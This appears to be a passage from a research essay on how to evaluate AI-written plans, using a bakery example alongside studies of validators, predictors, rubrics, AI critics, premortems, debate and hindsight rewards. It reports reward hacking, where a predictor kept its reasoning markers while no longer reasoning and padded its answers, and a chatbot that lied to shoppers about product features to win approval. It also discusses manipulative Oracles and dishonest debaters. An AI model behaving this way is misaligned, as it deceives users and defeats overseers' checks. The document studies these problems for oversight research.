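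Newer models need less help with such puzzles. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of ordinary Blocksworld problems by itself. But when they gave it 100 unsolvable problems, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54, all of which a validator would have rejected.

A validator can catch only the problems that follow from the facts in its description of the world. If nobody entered the width of the bakery's door, it will accept a plan to install a refrigerator that doesn't fit through the door. It would also accept every step of the night-baking plan. It would need to know how much power the ovens and refrigerators use to find that the plan misses its goal, and anyone who had those figures could see the flaw without a validator.

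People therefore use their judgement when they write the description. This work is worthwhile in a warehouse or factory, where one description serves for thousands of plans, but a new business or research plan may need its own. Evaluators can still use part of the method by listing everything a plan relies on and looking up whether it exists. In the Stanford study, this check would have caught the idea that relied on a dataset nobody had made and the one that needed access to the internals of commercial models.

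### Running a small trial

A trial doesn't require anyone to describe the world in advance. The bakers could bake at night for a week and read the electricity meter, which would show a saving of about 5%.

*HARPA* (Vasu, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems that propose AI research. The baseline is the method that generated the AI ideas in the Stanford studies. The paper's own system, also called HARPA, searches the literature for little-studied combinations of methods and measurements, and it receives a description of the software agent that will run the experiments. Twelve experts chose papers in their own fields, and each system wrote 40 proposals based on them. The agent, CodeScientist, then tried to carry out each proposal five times by writing and running code.

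CodeScientist succeeded with 20 of HARPA's proposals and 11 of the baseline's. It failed with 16 of HARPA's and 21 of the baseline's, and the remaining outcomes were uncertain. The average success rate per proposal, counting all five runs, was 24% for HARPA and 6.5% for the baseline.

A run counted as a success if the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, even if the results went against the hypothesis. The 24% therefore measures how often agents could carry out a plan, not how often the plan achieved what it promised. The bakery's plan would fail this kind of test because it depends on a closed grant.

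A failed run is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a flaw in the proposal or a mistake in the agent's code. If each run of a proposal has a 24% chance of success, five runs will all fail 25% of the time. If the chance is 6.5%, they will all fail 71% of the time. One failure is therefore weak evidence against a proposal. Repeated failures mainly show that this agent can't carry out the proposal, though a person or a better agent might.

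HARPA also had an advantage in this test because it had information about the agent's limits and used part of CodeScientist to turn its ideas into implementation plans. Some of the gap may come from tailoring proposals to CodeScientist, which is more useful to people who use that agent than to anyone else.

The experts had rated the same proposals on paper and gave HARPA's an average of 0.78 points more for feasibility on a 10-point scale. Vasu and colleagues conclude that expert judgements of feasibility track success in practice. This is encouraging, but it rests on the averages of two systems, so it doesn't show that the experts could tell which individual proposals would run.

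### Predicting results from past results

Trials take time and money, so researchers have trained models to predict the results. Vasu and colleagues had CodeScientist attempt 1,222 HARPA proposals and used the outcomes to train a small model. Given one proposal that had succeeded and one that had failed, the trained model picked the successful one 81% of the time, compared with 52% before training. This model, too, predicts whether the agent can run the experiment.

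Wen, Si and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which of two methods would perform better, which is closer to predicting a plan's value. On the 45 pairs that both the model and the experts judged, the model was right more often (64% against 49%), but this difference could be due to chance. Its 77% accuracy on the full test set is much firmer evidence that a model can learn to make these predictions.

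The ability to predict which idea would work came from training on results. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored 52%, even when it could consult earlier papers, and a reasoning model did little better. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own written explanations along with the results, it scored only 48%. So a language model's ability to argue sensibly about which idea will work is a poor indicator of its accuracy.

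The pairs came from published papers, which usually report that a new method beats older ones. A predictor could therefore score well by picking whichever method seemed newer. Wen, Si and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same when the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas hardly changed it. They also tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as favouring more specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. The predictor may have used some of these shortcuts, but they don't explain most of its success.

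In the earlier bell-curve model, a judge who ranks 77% of pairs correctly gives ratings that correlate at about 0.75 with true value, and the plan this judge rates best out of 10 has a true value of 1.15. At 64% accuracy, the rate for the 45 expert pairs, that value is 0.67, compared with 0.18 for the users in Planorama.

These figures assume that the predictor works as well on new plans as on the test pairs. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested it on 869 pairs of language methods and 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

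| Model | Language tasks | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 25% | 13% |
| Trained on outcomes alone | 77% | 46% |
| Trained to reason before answering | 71% | 49% |
| GPT-5, without special training | 61% | 46% |

Both studies presented each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the winner each time. Guessing independently each time would therefore score 25% on average, but a model that guessed once and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%. The trained models gave the same answer in both orders for over 85% of the language pairs. If they were equally consistent in other fields, they could score about 43% by luck, so the scores of 46% and 49% show little skill.

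The 77% may also overstate accuracy on new plans, because Mule and colleagues drew their training and test pairs from the same leaderboards and years. Wen, Si and colleagues trained on older papers and tested on newer ones, which is closer to judging a new plan. On that test set, Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67%, so it had learned something that carries over to other AI research.

Predictors of this kind need thousands of past comparisons with known results. They also only rank plans against each other, so if an AI writes ten plans that will all fail, even a perfect predictor will rank the least bad one first.

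### Using base rates

People can learn from past results without training a model. In reference class forecasting, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy, the forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds out how they went, and uses that record to adjust the estimate for the new one.

Most of the evidence concerns infrastructure. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34%, and roads 20%. Other researchers have disputed such figures, partly because an overrun looks larger when measured against an early estimate than against the budget at the start of construction.

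The British government turned this record into guidance in 2004, which let planners adjust an estimate without having to find the flaw in it. Planners who would accept a 50% chance of going over budget had to add 40% to the estimate for a rail project, and those who would accept only a 20% chance had to add 57%. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million, this gave budgets of about £357 million and £400 million.

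Adding 57% to every rail estimate can prevent disappointment on average, but it doesn't change which rail plan looks cheapest. Base rates help more when the choice is between different kinds of plan, such as a tram line and a bus lane.

The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. An AI's plan to halve the bakery's electricity bill could count as an energy-saving plan, a plan for a small business or a plan written by an AI. A broad class contains cases that differ from the new plan in important ways, while a narrow one contains few cases, which makes the estimated success rate less precise. If 20 of 100 similar plans worked, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If 2 of 10 worked, it runs from about 3% to 56%.

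When a plan has no precedent, forecasters can look for base rates for its individual steps. If a plan has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time. Evaluators may well miss this when they read the steps one by one. But base rates for steps don't show whether the steps lead to the goal. For example, bakers can almost always move their work to the night, so forecasters using this method would give the night-baking plan a high chance of success.

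Little data exists on how AI research plans turn out, and it goes out of date quickly. CodeScientist succeeded with 29% of the 1,222 HARPA proposals, which would be a fair starting estimate of its chance with another HARPA proposal. It would be a poor estimate for a newer agent or for proposals from a different system, and it again covers only whether the experiment runs.

### Checking a plan against a list

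Evaluators can check a plan against written criteria, called a rubric, even when they have no model of the world, no easy way to try the plan and no useful record. Goel and colleagues drew their rubrics from published papers. For each paper, a language model picked out up to three insights and described the problem the researchers faced before each one. For each problem, it then listed 15 things that any valid plan must contain. A second model cut each list to ten and kept the best problem from each paper.

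One goal, drawn from a paper, was to improve the instructions that language models follow when they use software tools. Some of the ten items in the grading rubric repeated requirements in the goal, such as that the process must be fully automatic. Others came from the paper's findings, such as that the process needs a way to decide when to stop revising. Grading was easier than planning because the grader saw both the goal and the rubric, while the model that wrote the plans saw only the goal.

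Experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. Their overall preference for the trained model's plans, in 70% of comparisons, hides a large difference between criteria:

| Criterion | Experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question thoroughly | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
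| Feasible, with few unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

Training on the rubrics made the plans more thorough but less feasible, with more needless steps and complexity. The grader was also meant to check efficiency, but it seems to have judged this poorly. As training went on, it rated the plans as more and more efficient, while a stronger model not used in the training rated them as less efficient.

Rubrics work better for checking whether a plan covers certain topics. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) turned 200 papers from a leading machine-learning conference into short research ideas, each with a list of yes-or-no questions about what a plan for it should contain. One idea was to measure whether a jailbroken model still gives useful answers. Its questions included whether the plan defined how to measure usefulness after a successful jailbreak, and whether it examined how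 the loss of usefulness depended on task difficulty. GPT-5's plans earned a yes on 62% of the questions on average.

Two people who answered the questions independently agreed 88% of the time, far more often than the researchers did when judging which safety proposal was better. One of the AI graders also matched the human answers about 90% of the time. Evidently, people can agree on whether a plan contains something even when they disagree about whether it will work.

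But a high score on such a rubric is only weak evidence of feasibility. Huang and colleagues left out timelines, logistics and the expertise a project needs, because a language model can't easily work these out from a paper. All the AI graders were lenient, giving more undeserved passes than undeserved fails, and some models raised their scores by writing longer plans. A plan graded on a rubric from a single paper may also lose points for leaving out a step that happened to be in that paper, even if another approach would work just as well.

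### How AI judges score feasibility

A simpler check is to ask a language model which of two plans is more feasible. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare research ideas from two systems. One was the paper's own InsightAgents, in which several copies of a model debate a proposal, and the other was the older AI Scientist-v2. Both judges strongly preferred the InsightAgents ideas for novelty and expected effectiveness, but preferred them for feasibility in only 26% and 16% of comparisons.

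The judges' written explanations suggest why they gave these scores. Ma and colleagues searched 270 explanations from comparisons that AI Scientist-v2 had won on feasibility. More than 80% mentioned that its plan used simple or standard resources. The explanations also often mentioned that the InsightAgents plan relied on human annotation (45% of one judge's explanations and 49% of the other's) or had many components (39% and 50%). Fewer than 10% mentioned computing power, and only one explanation called the InsightAgents plan infeasible, impossible or impractical.

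The judges therefore seem to have scored how easy a plan would be, with hardly any plans failing outright. Ease is useful to know, since researchers in the Stanford study dropped the costly human evaluation from several AI ideas. But an AI could learn to satisfy such a judge by proposing small, familiar experiments, whether or not they were worth running. The night-baking plan would also score well, since it needs no new equipment.

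This evidence is limited because a keyword in an explanation may not have caused the decision. In a more detailed analysis, another model sorted the judge's reasons in all 309 feasibility comparisons that InsightAgents lost to AI Scientist-v2. In 35% of them, the judge cited an unsolved problem that the plan depended on, which is a more serious objection than the plan having many parts. Nobody ran any of the experiments, so it isn't clear whether these objections were right. Two human researchers who ranked proposals on ten of the topics contradicted each other more often about feasibility than about any other quality.

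### When the check becomes a target

One objection to all these checks is that an AI trained to pass a check will learn to pass it without making better plans. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 plans are good, and 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones pass a check. Then 18 good plans and 24 bad ones pass, so 43% of the accepted plans are good, about twice the original share. If training then teaches the AI to write bad plans that pass 90% of the time, 18 good plans and 72 bad ones pass. Only 20% of the accepted plans are then good, the same share as without the check.

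Goel and colleagues saw this begin during training. The training grader's scores for the plans kept rising, but after about 120 steps the stronger model's scores no longer rose as fast. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the training grader to score them too highly.

Mule and colleagues ran into a cruder version of this problem while training a predictor. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section. The predictor stopped reasoning but kept the markers, so it still received the reward. When they penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated the same three or four sentences until the answer was long enough. They largely fixed the problem by first training the predictor on examples of proper reasoning.

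How easily an AI can exploit a check depends on what decides the result. A validator ignores style, so an AI can get a bad plan past it only by exploiting something missing from the description, such as the width of the door. An AI rewarded for experiments that run could propose trivial ones, but it couldn't make a broken program run by describing it well. Rubrics and AI judges respond to the text, which the AI controls.

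Trained predictors also use only the text. Mule and colleagues and Wen, Si and colleagues both suggest using their predictors to reward AI systems that generate ideas, but neither group trained a generator this way. The tests for shortcuts don't establish how accurate a predictor would remain when used as a reward, because nobody wrote the ideas in those tests to exploit it.

The objection is much weaker if developers keep the check out of training and use it only to reject plans. The AI then cannot learn what passes, although choosing the highest-scoring of many plans still favours those that happen to benefit from the check's errors. Developers can also use a separate check to tell when training has gone too far. Goel and colleagues used the stronger model to decide when to stop, and kept the version from step 100.

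A reserved check loses some of its value each time developers use it to make a decision, because they gradually select models that benefit from its errors as well. Goel and colleagues guarded against this by consulting human experts only once, after they had finished developing the model, so the model was unlikely to have learned to exploit those experts. But the experts also judged the plans without seeing them carried out, so they could still have shared a mistake with both graders.

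## Do critics, red teams and premortems find what raters miss?

Premortems, red teams (people whose job is to attack a plan or a system) and AI critics all rely on the idea that finding and checking one reason a plan will fail is easier than judging the whole plan. For example, a critic paid for each serious flaw in the night-baking plan might look up where a bakery's electricity goes and report that the refrigerators use most of it. The evaluator can check that claim with a meter in a day, without forecasting a year of bills.

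A plan works only if every necessary step works and the steps together reach the goal. Confirming that a plan is sound therefore means checking everything it depends on, but a single fact may be enough to confirm a fatal flaw. An objection that is itself a forecast can't be confirmed so easily. For example, "Customers won't buy bread baked at midnight" is about as hard to judge as the plan. Critics can also miss flaws, so a lack of objections doesn't show that a plan is sound.

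Telling a critic to look for flaws seems to matter, at least when the critic is a language model. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested whether 15 models would question a faulty premise. They did so much less often unprompted than when told to look for faults, and OpenAI's o4-mini objected unprompted only 4% of the time.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007 with *Performing a Project Premortem*, an article in the Harvard Business Review. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen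 the plan.

In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples. A team was developing algorithms for planners of military air campaigns, and a member who had been silent until then said the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem can't supply knowledge that nobody in the room has, so it is probably most useful when somebody there knows about the flaw and needs a reason to bring it up.

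In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. As Collins points out, Klein's article misdescribes this result, and it started the popular claim that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A longer list may contain more real flaws, more imaginary ones, or both, so the experiment doesn't show that premortems improve forecasts.

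In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared premortems with other ways of reviewing a plan. According to Collins, they asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

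Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect when 53 students considered a plan for responding to a security breach at a university. Students who imagined complete failure lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in groups made no detectable difference.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and neither experiment tested whether the plan would have worked. To change which plan an evaluator chooses, a premortem also has to lower confidence in bad plans more than in good ones.

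An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, comes closer to testing this. They gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. Senior academics scored the results and judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both original and plausible. The scenario came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying serious problems that the project's own team had not foreseen. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so the experiment compared only around 20 teams.

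Premortems by language models have given mixed results. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that made GPT-5.4 work through questions about what might go wrong before it wrote a plan. Across 100 tasks, its plans had an average of 1.48 fewer failures than with an ordinary prompt. Latent failures, which don't show up immediately, accounted for 0.58 of this reduction. Irreversible failures fell from 0.55 to about 0.37 per plan. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that combined a premortem with imagined scenarios, but found no significant change in the accuracy of models' forecasts. The results may differ because a planner can fix a problem it thinks of, while a forecaster still has to decide how likely the problem is.

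### Assigned and sincere critics

Devil's advocates, like many red teams, argue against a group's favoured option because someone asked them to. Their objections may have less effect than the same objections from someone who believes them.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Participants discussed a case with three other people and learned that two of them shared their preference for low compensation. In some groups, the third argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, the devil's advocate had mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held.

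Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by counting and rating the solutions people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned position and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, even the devil's advocate known to believe the argument, where the only obvious difference was the assignment.

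In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth suggests that people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending. Red teams may also have a simpler problem. If a red team has to object to every plan, the evaluator learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge each objection on its merits. The evaluator may then be tempted to treat the exercise as a formality.

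One remedy is to reward a red team only for flaws that someone else confirms, and to let it report that it found none. Another is to recruit people who already doubt the plan. Both remedies are inferences from the experiments, which studied how dissent affected other people's thinking, not whether the dissenter had found a real flaw. A devil's advocate who discovers that the bakery's grant has closed is right even if they privately support the plan. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that the evaluator can't look up.

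Assigned criticism can improve planning. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate and others dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. The devil's advocate groups based their plans on better assumptions but took longer. The researchers did not compare either method with sincere dissent.

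### AI critics and false alarms

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested a model that pointed out flaws in summaries to help human raters. OpenAI tested CriticGPT, which did the same for code, in 2024. People found more flaws with this help, but CriticGPT also flagged bugs that did not exist.

Current models still have both tendencies when they review scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. The AI reviewers also raised issues that no human reviewer had noticed. But as *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes, GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often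 correct than those in the top-rated human review. These were finished papers, so the critics could see the results.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research proposals, without the results, from papers submitted to the ICLR conference. They asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the idea. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the soundness scores that ICLR's reviewers had given the full paper, and excluded papers with middling scores.

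With an ordinary prompt, the models rejected only 26.0% of the unsound proposals on average, along with 8.2% of the sound ones. With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they rejected 80.1% of the unsound proposals but also 63.8% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The reviewers' scores may partly reflect results that the models couldn't see, so Ho and colleagues also had researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

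How much a critic improves the set of approved plans depends on its detection rate (the share of bad plans it rejects) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good plans it rejects). The table shows the effect on 100 plans, 20 of which would work. It counts every "sound" plan as one that would work, which is generous because a sound experiment can show that an idea fails. The last two critics are hypothetical.

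| Critic | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Approved plans that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 26.0% | 8.2% | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 80.1% | 63.8% | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 72.2% | 33.6% | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| Sharp critic with many false alarms | 90% | 60% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
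| Sharp critic with few false alarms | 90% | 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |

The strict prompt removes most bad plans, but it removes so many good ones that fewer than a third of the approved plans work. Losing good plans is tolerable if an AI can easily write more, as Leike argued about alignment proposals. It matters more when each plan takes a long time to prepare or when very few plans would work.

Adding critics to a panel can also make it too harsh. *Debate as Reward* (2026) used several copies of one language model to judge research ideas. The panel it adopted, with two analysts and an evaluator, approved only ideas labelled good in the test set, but just 30% of them. With a critic and a third analyst added, the panel approved 20% of the good ideas.

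### Flaws that look like strengths

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) studied which flaws AI critics miss. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers, made a flawed copy of each, and asked models which version was sounder. The typical experiment proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed only 2% of the text. For example, a flaw might give one method more tuning than its rival, so that a better score would no longer show that the method was better.

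Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in the year, did so for 43%, and random guessing would give 25%. These figures probably understate how well the models detect flaws in general, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models found easy and estimate that about 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. But the models could compare the flawed version with a better one, which someone who receives a single plan can't do.

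The model preferred some flawed versions because the flaw resembled good practice. In one case, the flawed version leaked information into an experiment that should not have had it, and the model preferred this version because it disclosed the leak, while the original left the procedure unspecified. In another, the model preferred the flawed design because it followed common practice in the field. A critic that favors common practice will also tend to reject sound plans that are unusual, such as selling the refrigerators' waste heat.

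Models also gave opposite assessments of the same detail. One flawed design left failed cases out of its success rate. The model rated this omission a red flag when the original design came first and a perfect solution when the flawed version came first. Either explanation might have convinced a reader who saw only that one.

When a model chose correctly in only one order, it usually named the planted flaw in its explanation. Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of these cases. Running a critic several times and checking every objection may therefore catch more flaws than accepting its verdict from a single run.

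### Many critics with one blind spot

Several critics find more flaws than one only if they miss different flaws. If each of five critics has a 50% chance of finding a plan's flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one will find it about 97% of the time. If they all find the same flaws, the chance stays at 50%. Adding independent critics also produces more false alarms. If each one objects to 10% of good plans, at least one of the five will object to about 41% of them.

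AI critics are probably closer to the second case than human critics are. In the study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, the AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms far more than the human reviewers did. The AI reviewers in the physics study by Liu and colleagues also shared a preference for AI-written plans, which suggests that using an AI critic from another company doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

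Developers often try to create variety by giving copies of a model different roles. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a system for automated research, starts from the observation that a model has no incentive to disprove its own idea. It has one agent propose bold hypotheses, a second check whether they fit the available hardware and time, and a third look for weaknesses. The third agent's role directs it to look for flaws but gives it no knowledge that the other agents lack. If the underlying model wrongly believes that ovens use most of a bakery's electricity, the critic may attack something else instead.

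Giving critics different sources of information would probably help more than giving them different roles. For example, one critic who can read the electricity meter has an advantage over five who have read only the same plan.

### Debate about a single step

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over whether an output is right, and a person judges the result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls debate one of the main approaches to supervising work that even an expert would find hard to judge directly, such as an AI agent's research project in the social sciences.

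Suppose one AI defends the night-baking plan and another attacks it, and each earns a reward only if the bakery's owner sides with it. The attacker challenges only the claim that moving the baking to the night will halve the electricity bill. The defender replies that the ovens draw 20 kilowatts, twice as much as the refrigerators, and that power is 25% cheaper at night. The attacker accepts both figures but points out that the ovens run for three hours a day and the refrigerators for 24, so the ovens use 60 kilowatt-hours a day and the refrigerators 240. The 25% discount would therefore cut the bill by about 5%, and even free electricity for the ovens would cut it by only about 20%.

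The owner no longer has to judge the whole plan, only whether the ovens run for about three hours a day, which any baker would know. Without the attacker, the owner might have drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate statement about the ovens' power.

Early experiments supported debate in a limited setting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several that compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An AI does something similar when it leaves the landlord's possible refusal out of its plan.

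It is harder to improve on consultancy when the consultant can argue for whichever answer it believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested oversight methods against this form of consultancy with human judges, and none did better. It also reported no known published test in which any method had beaten it with human judges and a leading AI model. These results leave open whether debate helps when the consultant is wrong because training rewarded it for convincing mistakes. That case is more relevant to approval reward.

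*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate lets a weaker judge assign better rewards to a stronger model's answers during training. It also cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, including one about hidden faults in code. In that comparison, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

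A judge may side with the better arguer. If the defender of night baking can make the running hours sound irrelevant, the owner may still approve the plan. Replacing the owner with an AI judge doesn't remove this risk. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that tournaments between ideas can settle on persuasive ideas instead of true ones, because one model is grading another.

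Debate also works badly when an argument is wrong but no single step is clearly wrong. Suppose a business plan's profit forecast is the product of ten figures, each 7% too high. The forecast is nearly twice what it should be, but the attacker can't point to a figure that looks unreasonable. In a related difficulty, called the obfuscated argument problem, a dishonest debater gives an argument so long and complicated that even an opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes progress on this problem using newer debate rules with mathematical guarantees. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about the debaters and the judge, and Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear whether debate or similar methods would work for the research judgements that people find hardest to supervise.

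## Does scoring a plan after its results are known solve the problem?

Critics and debates help an evaluator forecast what a plan will do. Delayed scoring removes the need for a forecast, because the AI gets its reward only after somebody has observed or simulated the plan's consequences. An evaluator who has seen a year of electricity bills will give the night-baking plan a low score, even if it looked convincing in January.

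A single result can still mislead, because good plans sometimes have bad luck. Plan A has a 5% chance of a benefit of 100, and plan B has an 80% chance of a benefit of 30. If people try each plan once, A does better 5% of the time, B does better 76%, and both fail 19%. Over many trials, the average rewards approach the plans' true values. Averaging doesn't help if developers reward only the best result in a large batch. Among 20 plans like A and 20 like B, the best result comes from a plan like A 64% of the time.

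| When the AI gets its reward | Errors this removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| At proposal | None of the evaluator's forecasting errors | Missed flaws, wishful thinking, persuasive wording |
| After simulated consequences | Forecasting errors that the simulator doesn't share | The simulator's own mistakes |
| After real consequences | Forecasting errors about everything observed so far | Luck, faulty measurement, later effects, manipulated results |

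### Advice judged in hindsight

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested rewards based on simulated consequences. They trained small language models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the model had access to the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the model which products met it.

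Liang and colleagues measured the true value of the advice by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the ratio of the cheapest suitable product's price to the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

During training, a larger model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. With immediate feedback, it judged the conversations without knowing how the purchases had turned out. With hindsight, it first learned the simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. These are the results for one of the small models on the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

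| Feedback during training | Customer satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The model trained on immediate feedback learned to please customers by giving them false information. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them had it.

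Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop in the same imaginary store, half with each kind of chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot straight away and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
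| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers' immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although customers of the first would have done better on average by never buying anything. Those customers' immediate ratings also did not detectably correlate with the true value of what they got. This is direct evidence that people can approve of bad advice and change their minds when they see the result, and that training on simulated results can reduce the problem. But a plan with many steps is harder to simulate than these short conversations about one purchase, with requirements chosen for the shoppers and answers written in advance.

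### When the simulator is wrong

The hindsight chatbot still gave useful advice when the weaker model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues explain why with two ways of valuing the same decision. In simplified form, if $U(s)$ is the value of an outcome $s$, then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s \mid \text{conversation})\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{decision})\,U(s)$$

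Here $b$ is what the evaluator expects after the conversation, and $P$ is what the simulator predicts will follow from the customer's decision. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the evaluator too optimistic. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the chatbot can't use it to change the simulator's predictions, though they may still be wrong.

This protection is weaker for plans, because an AI that writes a plan also decides which actions the simulator assesses. If the simulator wrongly attributes most of a bakery's electricity use to its ovens, a plan to bake at night will get a high reward for a predicted 50% saving. The AI no longer benefits from persuasive wording, but it can still learn to propose whatever the simulator overrates. Choosing the plan with the best simulated result out of 100 would favor plans that benefit from the simulator's errors, just as choosing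 the best-rated of 100 plans favors those that benefit from the evaluator's.

A simulator is therefore most useful when it contains knowledge that the evaluator lacks. One built from the bakery's hourly meter readings would immediately reveal the flaw in the night-baking plan, but a language model that has learned the same common misconceptions as the evaluator might miss it. In the shop, the simulator mainly had to report whether a product had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for processes with many stages and complicated causes.

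### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a form of delayed scoring for an Oracle AI that might manipulate its readers. Their counterfactual Oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the Oracle shuts down without a reward and people then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it against the true answer once that is known.

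If $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ is the Oracle's answer and $I_E$ is 1 during an erasure and 0 otherwise, one suitable reward is

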